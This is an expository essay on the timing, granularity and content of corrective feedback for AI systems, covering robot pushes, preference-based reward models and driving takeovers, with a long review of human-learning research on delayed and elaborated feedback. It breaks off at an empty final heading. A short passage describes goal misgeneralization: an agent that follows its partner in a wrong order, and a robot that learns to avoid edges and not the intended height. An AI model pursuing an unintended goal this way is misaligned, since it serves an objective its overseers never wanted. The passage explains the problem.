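# When corrective feedback should arrive for an AI system to learn the intended objective

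## What it means for a correction to come early or late

Corrective feedback is information that a person gives a learner about a mistake, so that the learner does better afterwards. People give it to machines as well as to pupils and athletes: they push robots back on course, rate the answers of language models and take the wheel from driving programs. Each time, they have to choose when to step in and how much to say. Educational psychologists have studied that choice in human learners for decades, comparing immediate with delayed feedback and bare verdicts with explanations. It is hard to ask whether their findings apply to the timing of corrections for machines without first defining "late", which researchers use in at least four ways.

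Suppose a household robot carries a cup of coffee from a cabinet to a table and holds it higher than the person sitting there would like. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), which studies robots that learn from pushes, uses a very similar scene. The person can push the arm down as soon as it rises, complain about the height once the cup is on the table, or say nothing until coffee spills on the carpet. She wants the cup held low in all three cases, but the robot gets quite different evidence of that preference.

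### Four meanings of "late"

A correction can come seconds late because people need time to notice a problem, decide that it matters and reach for the arm, while the robot keeps moving. If the robot records its position ten times a second, a push that comes two seconds late follows twenty recorded steps, and the learning program must work out which of them the push was meant to correct. Researchers call this credit assignment. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, encountered this problem in simulated driving, where a human supervisor took the controls whenever the program drove badly. They tried marking all 30 steps before each takeover as bad, but this worked poorly, which suggests that those steps included good driving as well as the mistake.

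A correction can also come at the end of a task instead of at each step. Even if it comes soon after the mistake, the attempt is over, so only the next one can benefit. Losey and colleagues distinguish their robot, which changed the rest of its current motion after a push, from earlier systems that used a correction to improve the next attempt.

A person who waits until the consequences are known judges with information she lacked before. After a spill, she may decide that a carrying height she had thought harmless was reckless, and she may not comment on a reckless carry that ended well. Zhu and colleagues had their supervisors grade how late they were by how far the mistake had progressed. Grade 1 was a minor slip, and grade 2 was a mistake that would lead to a crash within ten steps. At grade 3, only immediate action could prevent a crash, and at grade 4, the car had already crashed or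 the supervisor could no longer prevent it.

Finally, a correction can come late in a training run. The push on the robot's arm may come only half a second after the error and still be late in this sense, if the robot has already made thousands of attempts and settled on a way of carrying cups. Once training has ended, a correction may not last. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts spoken and written feedback by the stage at which a system receives it. If a user of a trained language model points out an error in step 3 of a calculation, the model can fix that answer, but the model itself is unchanged for the next task. Similar feedback during training changes the model's weights, which affects its later answers.

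In practice, these kinds of lateness tend to occur together. Zhu and colleagues increased the delay before each takeover as their driving program improved, reasoning that supervisors come to trust a better driver and watch it less closely. In data like these, corrections from late in training also come longest after the error, so comparing early with late training would not separate the effect of training stage from the effect of delay.

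### Granularity and content

Timing is easy to confuse with granularity, which is how much behaviour a piece of feedback refers to. The two can vary separately. The person at the table could wait until the end and then comment on each step of the motion, or interrupt halfway and reject the whole attempt.

Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, shows how much the granularity of comparison between corrected and planned paths can matter when the timing of corrections stays fixed. The study used 876 corrections from people supervising a robot arm during pick-and-place work. One version of the model compared the whole corrected path with the whole planned path, while another cut both paths into 30 matched points and compared them point by point. Each version then inferred where the person wanted the object to go. On a measure of mismatch that is zero for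 a perfect estimate, the whole-path version scored 0.70 and the point-by-point version 0.07. With a simpler, linear model the gap was much smaller (1.70 against 1.57), so the finer comparisons helped much only in a model flexible enough to use them.

Content is a separate matter from both. Researchers on human learning, among them Shute (2008), in *Focus on Formative Feedback*, distinguish three main kinds:

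- Verification feedback says only whether a response was right or wrong, or gives it a score. "Too high" is verification.
- Correct-answer feedback supplies the right response without explaining it, as when the person moves the arm to the height she wants.
- Elaborated feedback adds an explanation, a reason or a hint: "keep it low, because a cup that falls from there won't break".

With machines, the content of the feedback a person gives may differ from the content that training uses. Tayal and colleagues describe methods that range from training on a full written critique to reducing the judgment to a single number. A person may explain at length why one answer is better than another, and the training procedure may use only which answer they preferred.

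The effect of delay can be hard to isolate in experiments because feedback given at the end of a task is often also coarse and brief. If a robot learns badly from a single score at the end, the cause may be the delay, the coarseness of the score, or the lack of explanation.

### Rewards, policies and interactive training

A reward function assigns a number to behaviour, with higher numbers for better behaviour. A policy is the rule a system uses to pick an action in each situation. In the cup example, the reward might be a weighted sum of points for a low path, an upright cup and a prompt arrival, and the policy would turn the robot's position into motor commands. People usually recognise good behaviour when they see it but struggle to specify the reward function, so engineers often estimate it from human judgments.

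A reward model is the result of such an estimate: a model that predicts how a person would score a behaviour. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, set out the usual recipe for language models. An annotator sees two responses, A and B, to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives each response a score r, and those scores imply a probability for the annotator's choice:

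P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores imply a 50% chance that the annotator picks A. A lead of one point implies 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that annotators actually made come out as probable as possible. A second stage then trains the policy to produce responses that score highly without straying too far from the model that wrote the originals. (A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains the policy on the comparisons directly.)

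In interactive training, people respond to what a system's current policy does, and their responses change the policy that acts next. In the driving experiments, the supervisor took over when the program made a mistake and gave back control once the road was safe. The program then retrained on the recording before its next drive. A program that instead copies a fixed set of demonstrations tends to drift into situations they never covered, where its errors compound.

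Interactive training avoids some of that, but it makes the training data depend on when the person acts. Zhu and colleagues describe a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the supervisor steps in just before the crash, the recording shows how to avoid trees but not how to stay on the path. They measured the effect of delay with a simulated humanoid, using an expert program in place of a human supervisor so that they could set the delay while keeping the amount of expert data equal. Average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

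### Corrections as evidence about an objective

Objective inference means estimating from a person's feedback what goal or reward that person has in mind. The standard tool is Bayes' rule:

P(objective | correction) ∝ P(correction | objective) × P(objective)

The last factor, the prior, is how plausible the objective was before the correction. The middle one, the likelihood, is how probable this correction would be from someone who had that objective. Multiplying the two, then rescaling so that the probabilities of all candidate objectives sum to one, gives the objective's probability after the correction. For example, a robot might start by assigning equal probability to "keep the cup low" and "just be quick". If a person with the first objective would push the arm down 60% of the time and a person with the second only 10% of the time, one downward push raises the probability of "keep the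 cup low" from 50% to about 86%.

The likelihood contains the assumptions about people. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, in which a person is exponentially more likely to choose an option the more reward it brings under her objective. Comparisons fit this model easily, and so does the off switch. Someone who presses it has chosen "everything up to now, then stop" over "everything up to now, then carry on".

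Under that reading, if the reward is a sum over steps, the steps before the press appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. Pressing the switch late, as the cup begins to tip, is then strong evidence about spills but no evidence about how high the robot carried the cup. The person's earlier silence could even count in favour of that height, since she could have stopped the robot and did not. Zhu and colleagues tested a method that rests on a similar assumption and treats driving as good if it happened well before a takeover. On a simulated highway, all of its drives ended in a crash or off the proper roadway. A method that only copied the supervisors' actions failed in 85% of drives, and their own method, which used the supervisors' grades of lateness, failed in 34%.

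The timing of a correction can also be evidence of the intended goal. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) applies Bayes' rule to the time at which a person pushes the robot, using how likely the person was to step in at that moment under each possible goal. In data from 120 participants, combining timing with the place and direction of the first grip located the goal better than using either alone, as long as the analysis left out corrections from the last tenth of the robot's path. When those were included, the combination did worse than the place and direction of the grip alone. Many participants had waited until nearly the end, when little of the motion remained to learn from.

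### Learning too much, or the wrong thing

Overcorrection means changing more of the learned objective or behaviour than the person intended. Stephan and colleagues give the example of a language model that is told not to use emojis in emails to the user's boss and then applies the instruction to prompts unrelated to the boss.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an AI system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, where that goal had fitted the training feedback. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following its partner, although it lost reward by doing so. It still navigated around obstacles well, so the failure was not a loss of ability.

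Goal misgeneralization can occur even when every piece of feedback is correct. If a robot carries a cup too high but receives corrections only when the cup nears the edge of the table, it could learn to avoid edges. That would fit all of its feedback, but the robot would keep carrying the cup too high everywhere else.

### Reading the human studies

Studies of human learners report their results as effect sizes, written d or g. An effect size is the difference between two groups' means divided by their standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around the mean. In an experiment from *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, people sorted items into categories and averaged 82% correct with immediate feedback and 74% with deferred feedback. The standard deviations were 8 and 7 points, so d was about 1.1, a large effect.

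A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes of many studies into a weighted average and tests whether effects vary with features of the studies, such as the timing of feedback. In *Supporting learning from text*, Swart, Nielen and Sikkema-de Jong (2019) combined 104 comparisons of reading with and without feedback, covering 6,124 readers, and found an average effect size of 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader with feedback scored higher than about 64% of readers without it.

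Such averages depend on what each study meant by "immediate" and "delayed." Swart and colleagues count feedback as immediate whether it comes during reading or after the whole text. An experiment that Shute reviews treats waits of 10, 20 and 30 seconds as delays. *Effects of AI-based real-time feedback on students' motor-skill performance in physical education*, a recent meta-analysis, sets no limit in seconds and counts feedback as immediate if it arrives in time to inform ongoing practice or the next attempt. Applying a human result to a machine therefore requires starting from the actual delay. A 30-second wait, which is short in a classroom, spans 300 steps for a robot arm that records its position ten times a second.

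## Immediate and delayed feedback in human learners

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists expected immediate feedback to work best, largely because it did for animals. A pigeon that presses a key for food learns much less about which action earned the food if it arrives even a few seconds late. *Delaying feedback promotes transfer of knowledge despite student preferences* (Mullet, Butler and colleagues, 2014) traces how behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner applied this finding to education. Skinner observed in 1954 that pupils might wait 24 hours for a marked paper, and found it "surprising that this system has any effect whatsoever".

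*Learning from Feedback* (Smith and Kimball, 2010) describes studies from the early 1960s in which schoolchildren had to learn which of two options was right. They learned better when feedback came a few seconds after their choice than when it came immediately. Later researchers found a similar advantage in teenagers and undergraduates, with delays from 15 seconds to four days, and named it the delay-retention effect. But of the 39 studies of long-term retention that Smith and Kimball counted, 16 favoured delayed feedback, 12 favoured immediate feedback and 11 found no significant difference.

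### Classrooms and laboratories

*Timing of Feedback and Verbal Learning* (Kulik and Kulik, 1988), a meta-analysis of 53 studies, is the best-known attempt to make sense of this disagreement. In 9 of 11 studies that used real classroom quizzes, students learned more from immediate feedback than from feedback given between the end of the quiz and a week later. Delayed feedback did better in 13 of 14 experiments on learning test content, in which people answer questions, get feedback and later take the test again. Studies of list learning, where people memorise items such as word pairs, split 16 to 11 in favour of immediate feedback, and many of their delays lasted only seconds. These counts show which timing did better in each study, but not by how much.

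Kulik and Kulik gave more weight to the classroom studies and advised teachers to return quiz results as quickly as possible. Mullet and colleagues reexamined those studies and found serious flaws in many of them. One study gave the immediate group feedback twice, straight away and again later, but gave the delayed group feedback only once. Others measured how quickly students learned the material rather than how much they remembered afterwards. Mullet and colleagues knew of only one sound classroom study in which immediate feedback led to better results on a later test.

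Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2007) point out in *The Effect of Type and Timing of Feedback on Learning* that several studies varied the type of feedback along with its timing. These studies compared ordinary marked papers, returned after a delay, with a device that made students keep answering each question until they got it right. The students with the device did better, but this could be because they got feedback sooner or because they had to work out the answer.

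Mullet and colleagues compared immediate and delayed feedback in a university engineering course. Students did weekly homework online and received a full worked solution to every problem, either just after the deadline or a week later. They had to open the solutions to get credit. The exams used new problems on the same concepts, so memorising the homework answers would not have been enough. In the first semester, one section got immediate feedback and the other got delayed feedback. The 24 students in the analysis did about equally well on the homework (83% and 81% correct). On the exams, the delayed group got 92% right and the immediate group 84%, a difference that Mullet and colleagues report as a d of 0.75.

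Students in the "immediate" feedback group saw the solutions an average of 4.1 days after doing the work, because some finished well before the deadline and did not open the solutions at once. In the delayed group, the average was 11.6 days. The experiment therefore cannot show how either delay would compare with feedback a few seconds after each answer.

In the second semester, each of 36 students alternated between immediate and delayed feedback from week to week. Delayed feedback again led to better exam results. Yet of the students who answered a survey at the end, 90% strongly preferred immediate feedback, none preferred delayed feedback, and 79% believed that they had benefited a lot more from immediate feedback. Learners' preferences therefore seem to be a poor guide to when feedback helps them.

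But both experiments were small and took place in the same course. *ManyClasses 1* (2021) addressed this weakness by running one comparison across 38 college classes. The classes had 2,081 students, according to Campus Technology's *Indiana U Researchers Create New Model for Studying Student Learning at Scale* (2021). WFIU (2021), an Indiana public radio station, reported that the classes covered 15 campuses of five institutions and that the teachers helped design the intervention to resemble something they would really do. Within each class, the researchers randomised whether feedback on assignments came immediately or a few days later, then compared students' performance on later class assessments.

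The overall estimate for the effect of timing was 0.002 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05), where zero means no difference. The researchers had also listed in advance 40 features of classes and students that might change the effect, but none credibly did. They found hints that delay might help a little in certain kinds of classes, but the sample included few of these.

If large effects were cancelling out to give an average near zero, at least some of the 40 features should probably have predicted them. For ordinary coursework and delays of a few days, *ManyClasses 1* is much stronger evidence than either the old classroom studies or the engineering course, and it suggests that timing makes little difference on average. Larsen, Elliott and colleagues found much the same over a shorter delay in *Timing's not everything*. They gave 41 medical students feedback either after each question or after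 each block of questions, and the two were equally effective.

Whether people get feedback at all can matter much more than when they get it. In the first experiment by Butler and colleagues, 48 students read short passages, took a multiple-choice test and returned the next day to answer the same questions from memory. They got 70% right on questions that had come with feedback and 51% on questions that had not. They got 73% right when the feedback came after ten minutes and 68% when it was immediate, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, with a one-day delay and a final test a week later, delayed feedback did better.

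### Correcting second-language learners

Correcting a pupil in the middle of a conversation interrupts it, but a teacher who waits may have to remind the pupil what they said. According to *The timing of corrective feedback in second language learning* (2025), most theories of second-language learning make no explicit claim about timing, but their accounts of how people learn imply that immediate correction is better.

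*Optimal timing of treatment for errors in second language learning* (Xu and Zeng, 2023) reviewed 20 studies that directly compared immediate and delayed correction. In nine of them, immediate correction did better on at least one measure or for some learners. Eight found no significant difference, and three favoured delay. In one of those three, the immediate feedback came from a computer program and the delayed feedback from other students, so timing may not have been the cause. Xu and Zeng conclude that there is no definite answer about which timing is better.

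The effect of timing varied with how openly the teacher corrected. Immediate feedback tended to do better than delayed feedback when the correction was implicit, such as a recast, in which the teacher repeats the learner's sentence in its correct form without saying that anything was wrong. When feedback was explicit, most studies found no difference. Timing also seemed to matter more in text chat than in computer exercises.

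One explanation is that a learner has to compare her own sentence with the correct one while she still remembers it. Xu and Zeng cite an estimate that she can do this for about 40 seconds. A recast that comes after the conversation does little to show her which sentence it refers to, which is a human version of the credit assignment problem. An explicit correction can identify the error, so delaying it may do less harm.

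This explanation does not fit all the findings in the review. Immediate feedback had an advantage mainly over feedback at the end of the task. When the delay was a day or more, most studies found no difference, although the learner's memory of her own sentence should have been worse by then. This may be because several of the studies with long delays used explicit feedback, but 20 studies are too few to separate the effect of feedback type from the effect of delay.

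### How a delay might help

The best-supported explanation for a benefit of delayed feedback is spacing. People remember material better if they study it on separate occasions than if they study it twice in a row. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) describes a common account of this effect, in which a later session strengthens the memory by reminding the learner of the earlier one. Feedback on a correct answer gives the learner another chance to study it, which adds little if it comes at once but works as spaced repetition if it comes later.

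Smith and Kimball tested the timing of feedback with 103 students and 64 trivia facts. The students studied each fact, took a first test on it several minutes later, and saw the correct answer either immediately after answering or about eight minutes later. They took the test again after a week. In the basic comparison, delaying feedback made students 15 percentage points more likely to repeat a correct first answer, but made no reliable difference to whether they corrected a wrong one.

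When Smith and Kimball also gave some facts one more study trial, about eight minutes after the feedback, immediate feedback did as well as delayed feedback. The benefit of delay also disappeared when they doubled the time between the first study session and the first test, which spread the learning out more. We would expect both results if spacing caused the benefit.

The spacing effect also implies that a delay can be too long. *Distributed practice in verbal recall tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) combined 839 measurements from 317 experiments and found that the longer people must remember material, the longer the best gap between study sessions. When people must remember it for a long time, Smith and Kimball put the best gap at 5% to 20% of that time. For a test a week away, that would be roughly 8 to 34 hours.

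The engineering results fit this account fairly well, because the students had solved most of the homework correctly and so had right answers to strengthen. It is less clear why *ManyClasses 1* found no benefit from a delay of a few days. One possibility is that students in real courses revise anyway. A single extra study trial was enough to remove the benefit in Smith and Kimball's experiment, and a term of lectures and revision provides many. The engineering students had lectures and study groups too, however, so revision cannot be the whole story. Spacing also fails to explain why delay sometimes helps people to correct answers that were wrong at first. (It depends on how human memory works, so whether anything similar happens in machines is a separate question.)

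A simpler explanation is that delayed feedback comes closer to the final test and is therefore fresher. Metcalfe, Kornell and Finn (2009), in *Delayed versus immediate feedback in children's and adults' vocabulary learning*, controlled for this by keeping the time between feedback and test the same. Sixth-graders still remembered more new words after delayed feedback. Mullet and colleagues tested the explanation by comparing homework due at different times before the exam. If freshness were the cause, the benefit should have shrunk for older homework. With one or two weeks between deadline and exam, students in the section that had to open the solutions scored 81% with delayed feedback and 67% with immediate feedback. With three or four weeks, the scores were 81% and 63%.

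In an older explanation, Kulhavy and Anderson proposed in 1972 that a mistake still fresh in memory interferes with learning the right answer. Delayed feedback gives the learner time to forget the mistake. This would explain a benefit of delay for answers that were wrong at first, which spacing does not explain.

The evidence that delayed feedback helps learners by letting them forget their errors is weak. Smith and Kimball tested for this benefit and did not find it. In one condition, where students took an extra test after the feedback, delay made them 15 percentage points less likely to correct a mistake. Mullet and colleagues note that people are often good at remembering their errors, and that reminding them of an error when the delayed feedback arrives does not seem to harm learning. Their exams also used new problems, so old wrong answers had little to interfere with. *Applying a connectionist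 description of feedback timing*, by Clariana, Wagner and Roher Murphy, starts from a memory model that predicts the opposite, that people will remember their first responses better after delayed feedback than after immediate feedback.

### Attention, dependence and finding one's own mistakes

Delay can also do harm, because learners may have lost interest by the time feedback arrives. Mullet and colleagues tested this in the second semester of their engineering course by making the solutions optional to open for one section. Those students opened 47% of them, compared with 94% in the section where opening them was compulsory, and did worse on the exams. The advantage of delayed feedback was also smaller (d = 0.23 instead of 0.57).

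This could explain part of the difference between classrooms and laboratories. In many of the older classroom studies, students with immediate feedback went through the quiz together in class, while the others got their papers back a week later and could ignore them. In most laboratory experiments, people have to look at the feedback whenever it arrives. The evidence from the engineering course is only suggestive, however, because the difference between the two values of d was not statistically significant and delayed feedback still did slightly better when students could ignore it. For immediate feedback to do better, students in the older studies would have had to neglect delayed feedback much more than these students did. Loss of attention also can't explain why delay helps in the laboratory. Feedback can also come too early for the learner's attention, and Swart and colleagues found it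 less effective during reading than directly afterwards.

Another argument against immediate feedback is that learners come to depend on it. In research on motor skills, this is called the guidance hypothesis, which Salmoni and colleagues published in 1984. Constant feedback guides people to the right movement during practice, but they may do badly once it stops. Shute (2007), in an earlier version of her review, describes a 1989 experiment in which people practised a simple timed movement and got feedback either after every attempt or only after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts. People who got feedback less often did worse during practice but better on a later test.

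If less frequent feedback helps learners by keeping them from depending on it, it should look worse or no better at first and show its benefit later, on a test without feedback. Motor-learning researchers came to accept that the effect depends on when they measure it, so they began to prefer tests about 24 hours after practice to tests right after it. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* tested this with a preregistered analysis and found no significant change between the immediate and delayed tests. This result removes much of the support for treating dependence as a general rule, though it does not prove that learners never become dependent.

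These experiments also don't isolate the effect of delay, because feedback given after every fifteenth attempt comes later for most attempts but also less often. A closer test is an experiment Shute also reviews, in which people learning concepts waited up to 30 seconds for feedback. People with delayed feedback learned more slowly at first, but a week later they were better at applying what they had learned to something new. Dependence could explain that pattern, and so could more careful thinking during the wait.

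The last proposed mechanism is that a delay gives people the chance to find their own mistakes. Shute suggests that immediate feedback may make learners less careful and that waiting may encourage them to check their work. In the first experiment by Butler and colleagues, students had to keep choosing until they found the right answer for one group of questions, and were shown it for another. They remembered 71% of the answers in both cases. But these students already knew they had made a mistake when they looked again, so the experiment does not test whether people benefit from noticing a mistake on their own.

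Shute also describes a study of a computer tutor for programming that comes closer. One version of the tutor stopped students at each error and made them fix it before continuing. A second marked errors immediately but let students decide when to fix them, and a third gave feedback only when students asked for it, so they could look for mistakes first. Students using the first version finished fastest, and all three groups did equally well on the tests afterwards. The chance to find their own errors slowed students down without improving their results, although a test that required them to debug unfamiliar programs might have been a fairer measure of what they had gained.

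## Right-or-wrong marks, correct answers and explanations in human learners

Besides deciding when to give feedback, a teacher has to choose between a right-or-wrong mark (verification feedback), the correct answer and an explanation (elaborated feedback). The evidence is mixed on whether more information helps students learn more. Shute cites seven studies in which students learned more from elaborated feedback than from briefer messages, and six in which the extra information made no difference.

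How much an explanation helps may depend on when it arrives. An explanation takes longer to read than a right-or-wrong mark, and a learner in the middle of a task has less attention to spare for it. The meta-analysis of reading studies by Swart and colleagues is especially useful here because it sorted feedback by timing and content together.

### Feedback during and after reading

In these studies, people read texts and answered questions, either after each segment or once they had finished. Every effect size compares readers who got feedback on their answers with readers who got none. The average effect size was 0.46 for feedback directly after reading and 0.23 for feedback during reading. The table splits these averages by what the feedback contained, with 95% intervals and the number of comparisons in brackets.

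| Feedback | Directly after reading | During reading |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 0.14 (−0.21 to 0.48; 12) | 0.39 (0.14 to 0.64; 11) |
| Correct answer | 0.61 (0.27 to 0.96; 13) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.30; 30) |
| Elaborated | 0.92 (0.42 to 1.42; 6) | 0.25 (0.08 to 0.42; 24) |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.92 means that the average reader given explanations scored higher than about 82% of readers given no feedback. For right-or-wrong marks given after reading, the figure is only 56%. Correct answers and explanations given after reading both helped reliably more than right-or-wrong marks, but the difference between correct answers and explanations could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). When feedback came during reading, the effects of the different kinds did not differ reliably.

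Swart and colleagues analysed feedback during reading and feedback after reading separately, so they did not directly test whether content matters more after reading. For a rough check using their published figures, the average for explanations was 0.78 higher than for right-or-wrong marks after reading, but 0.14 lower during reading. These gaps differ by 0.92, about 2.7 times the standard error of that difference if the averages are independent. Researchers usually treat anything above 2 standard errors as significant, so the pattern is probably not due to chance alone.

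Their explanation is that feedback during reading interrupts comprehension. To understand a text, a reader has to use her limited working memory to connect its parts with each other and with what she already knows. A question and feedback on her answer distract her from this. She can absorb a right-or-wrong mark in a moment, but an explanation takes longer and may repeat what she has just read. Once she has finished the text, she can use the same explanation to repair her understanding.

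Some other results fit this account. Before computers, students often had to uncover their feedback by lifting a flap or rubbing a page with a special pen. During reading, this feedback had an average effect of 0.10, compared with 0.30 for feedback on a screen, though the difference was borderline significant. But Swart and colleagues acknowledge that theories of working memory could also predict the opposite result, because questions and feedback along the way might help readers group information and so reduce the load on their memory. They could not measure that load, so interruption remains a plausible explanation that nobody has tested directly.

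A more basic weakness of the timing comparison is that the studies also differed in other ways. About 79% of the comparisons with secondary school students used feedback during reading, against 62% of those with university students. Feedback of any kind had an average effect of 0.09 in secondary school students and 0.50 in university students, so some of the apparent harm from interruption could be an effect of age. Computers delivered the feedback in 23 of the 31 comparisons after reading (74%) and 41 of the 69 during reading (59%), which could also have favoured the later feedback.

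The figure of 0.92 rests on only six comparisons, whose results varied widely. The sorting by time was also uncertain, because two sets of coders agreed less about timing than about any other feature of the studies. Their agreement score for timing was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Swart and colleagues found only one experiment that compared the two timings directly, by Peverly and Wood in 2001. Its result was the opposite, with students who got feedback during reading doing better on the experimenters' own comprehension test than students who got it afterwards. The groups did not differ on a standardised test. With ten students in each group, the experiment is far too small to settle which timing is better. Interruption also did no visible harm to students using the programming tutor that Shute describes.

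### Two meta-analyses that disagree

Evidence from other subjects partly supports the ranking in the after-reading column. *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students' learning outcomes* (Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen, 2015) combined 70 effect sizes from 40 studies. Explanations had an average effect of 0.49, correct answers 0.32 and right-or-wrong marks 0.05. The advantage of explanations was greatest for higher-order learning, which requires people to draw inferences or apply what they know to something new. Swart and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which explanations helped readers more than correct answers did on questions that required inference, but not on questions about definitions.

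A later meta-analysis of digital feedback found the reverse order. It covered 116 interventions from articles published between January 2004 and January 2019. Simple feedback, such as a right-or-wrong mark, had the largest average effect (0.64), and the most detailed feedback, such as a correct answer with an explanation, had the smallest (0.21).

The overall effect in this meta-analysis was 0.41, but it fell to 0.23 when the researchers corrected for missing studies. Small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, which leaves a gap on one side of a plot of effects against their precision. The researchers estimated that 25 results were missing and filled them in. This correction is shaky because it depends on an earlier step, in which they reduced five extremely large effects to a less extreme value. Without that step, the same method found nothing missing.

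Differences in control groups could explain much of the disagreement over explanations. In 66 of the 116 interventions, the control group also got some feedback, and the average effect was 0.27. In the other 50, it got none, and the average was 0.61. Suppose that right-or-wrong marks improve scores by 0.3 over no feedback and explanations improve them by 0.6. A study comparing explanations with right-or-wrong marks would then find an effect of 0.3, the same as a study comparing right-or-wrong marks with no feedback. If researchers tend to compare explanations with simpler feedback, averages that pool both kinds of study will make explanations look less effective than they are. Swart and colleagues avoided this problem by including only control groups without feedback.

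Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen also separated simple from higher-order learning, whereas the later researchers pooled them, along with social and motor skills, and suggest this as one reason for their different result. If many of their studies tested recall, the pooled average would hide a benefit that appears mainly in harder tasks. They also suggest that long explanations may give learners too much to process. This resembles the interruption account but would apply even to feedback given after a task.

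Their last analysis put several features of feedback into one statistical model. After they allowed for the type of control group, the best predictor of the results was the focus of the feedback, meaning whether it concerned the task, the process of doing it, the learner's management of her own work or the learner herself. Feedback about the process contributed most clearly. Once the model included focus, neither timing nor the amount of detail improved the prediction. The advantage of simple feedback may therefore have come from other differences between the studies. But this is only weak evidence that timing has no effect, because 116 varied interventions are not many for separating the effects of half a dozen features.

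I give the ranking from the later meta-analysis little weight as evidence against explanations, because the control groups were mixed and the ranking did not remain a separate predictor. The ranking does count against the simpler idea that a longer message is always better.

### What the extra information is about

*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) covers a much larger collection, with 994 effect sizes from 435 studies. With extreme values removed, the average effect was 0.48. Rewards and punishments, which give a learner little information about the task, had an effect of 0.24. Corrective feedback, which included both right-or-wrong marks and correct answers, had an effect of 0.46, and "high-information" feedback had an effect of 0.99.

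Wisniewski and colleagues counted feedback as high-information only if it went beyond correction and also helped students monitor their own attention, emotions or motivation as they learned. That last figure therefore does not measure the effect of a teacher simply writing more. They think high-information feedback works because students find out why they made a mistake and how to avoid it. This fits the finding that the focus of digital feedback mattered more than its detail.

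The average of 0.99 comes from only 42 effect sizes, which varied widely. The full collection also includes many studies that compared students before and after feedback without a control group. These averaged 0.63, against 0.42 in controlled studies, probably because some students would have improved anyway. Wisniewski and colleagues did not analyse timing, so their results cannot show whether high-information feedback works better at one moment than another.

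### Feedback that makes people do worse

In the same collection, 17% of the effects were negative, meaning that people did worse with feedback. Kluger and DeNisi had already reported such results in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), a meta-analysis of 131 studies, some from outside education. The average effect was positive, but about a third of the effects were negative.

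Some of these negative results must be due to chance. If the true effect of feedback is 0.4 and a small study measures it with a standard error of 0.4, the study will find a negative effect about one time in six. But chance would not explain why some kinds of feedback do worse than others.

Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback can direct people's attention to the details of the task, their motivation for doing it, or themselves. Their results suggested that feedback becomes less effective as attention moves away from the task and towards the self. For example, a student who makes a mistake in a calculation keeps thinking about the calculation if the feedback is about the faulty step, but may start thinking about herself if it is about her ability. Shute notes that grades showing how students compare with their peers tend to impede learning, especially when the feedback is otherwise vague.

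Wisniewski and colleagues found a related pattern in which 21% of the effects on motivation were negative, and 86% of the interventions behind those negative effects were rewards or punishments with little information. The meta-analysis of digital feedback fits this pattern less well. Feedback about the learner herself had a high average effect there, but relatively few interventions used it, and the paper calls the result inconclusive.

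On this evidence, explanations are not the main source of harm. Even a brief message can damage learning if it makes the learner worry about her standing. An explanation can do harm in a different way, by interrupting her or taking more attention than she can spare.

### Explanations and later tests

Comparing explanations with correct answers within one experiment avoids most of the problems of comparing separate studies. Corral and Carpenter (2024), in *Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation*, did this in six experiments, analyzing data from 1,479 students in total. The students studied slides about research methods and then saw 12 descriptions of studies. Some of these studies were true experiments, and others had a flaw, such as a lack of random assignment.

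Half of the students judged each description before seeing the answer, and the other half saw the answer without judging first. Within each half, some students learned only whether the study was a true experiment, while others also got an explanation. Students who judged the descriptions had the same 30 seconds to study the feedback whether or not it included an explanation. On the final test, all the students classified 12 new descriptions, then answered multiple-choice questions about what was wrong with a study or how to fix it.

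Corral and Carpenter mainly wanted to know whether judging examples works better than observing them, and they found no difference. They moved the test later in successive experiments to give any difference time to emerge, so their results also show how the advantage of explanations varied with the delay before the test.

On tests immediately after learning, students who had seen explanations classified more of the new descriptions correctly, by about 14 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second. On tests ten minutes later, the advantage was 7 points in one experiment and 5 in another. It was 5 points after two days and 4 after a week, when it was no longer statistically significant. On the multiple-choice questions, the advantage was about 8 points in each of the first two experiments and was not significant in any of the later ones.

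The advantage of explanations shrank mostly because the students who received them did worse on the later tests than on the immediate ones. They classified about 70% of the descriptions correctly on the immediate tests and 62% after a week. Students who saw only correct answers scored about 57% and 59%. Guessing would give 50%, so they had learned little and had little to forget.

Corral and Carpenter did not assign students at random to different delays, and the two experiments with a ten-minute delay took place at a different university from the rest. However, the advantage still shrinks without those two experiments. The experiments with longer delays were also smaller, with fewer than 200 students each, so a real advantage of 4 points after a week could easily have failed to reach significance. The results don't rule out a lasting benefit from explanations, but an immediate test probably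 exaggerates it.

The benefit of feedback as a whole does not seem to fade in the same way. In the reading studies, Swart and colleagues found an average effect of 0.32 on immediate tests and 0.30 on tests one to ten weeks later. These averages combine all three kinds of feedback, and the later one is imprecise, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.57. They are compatible with explanations losing some of their advantage over correct answers while feedback keeps its advantage over no feedback.

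### Timing and content together

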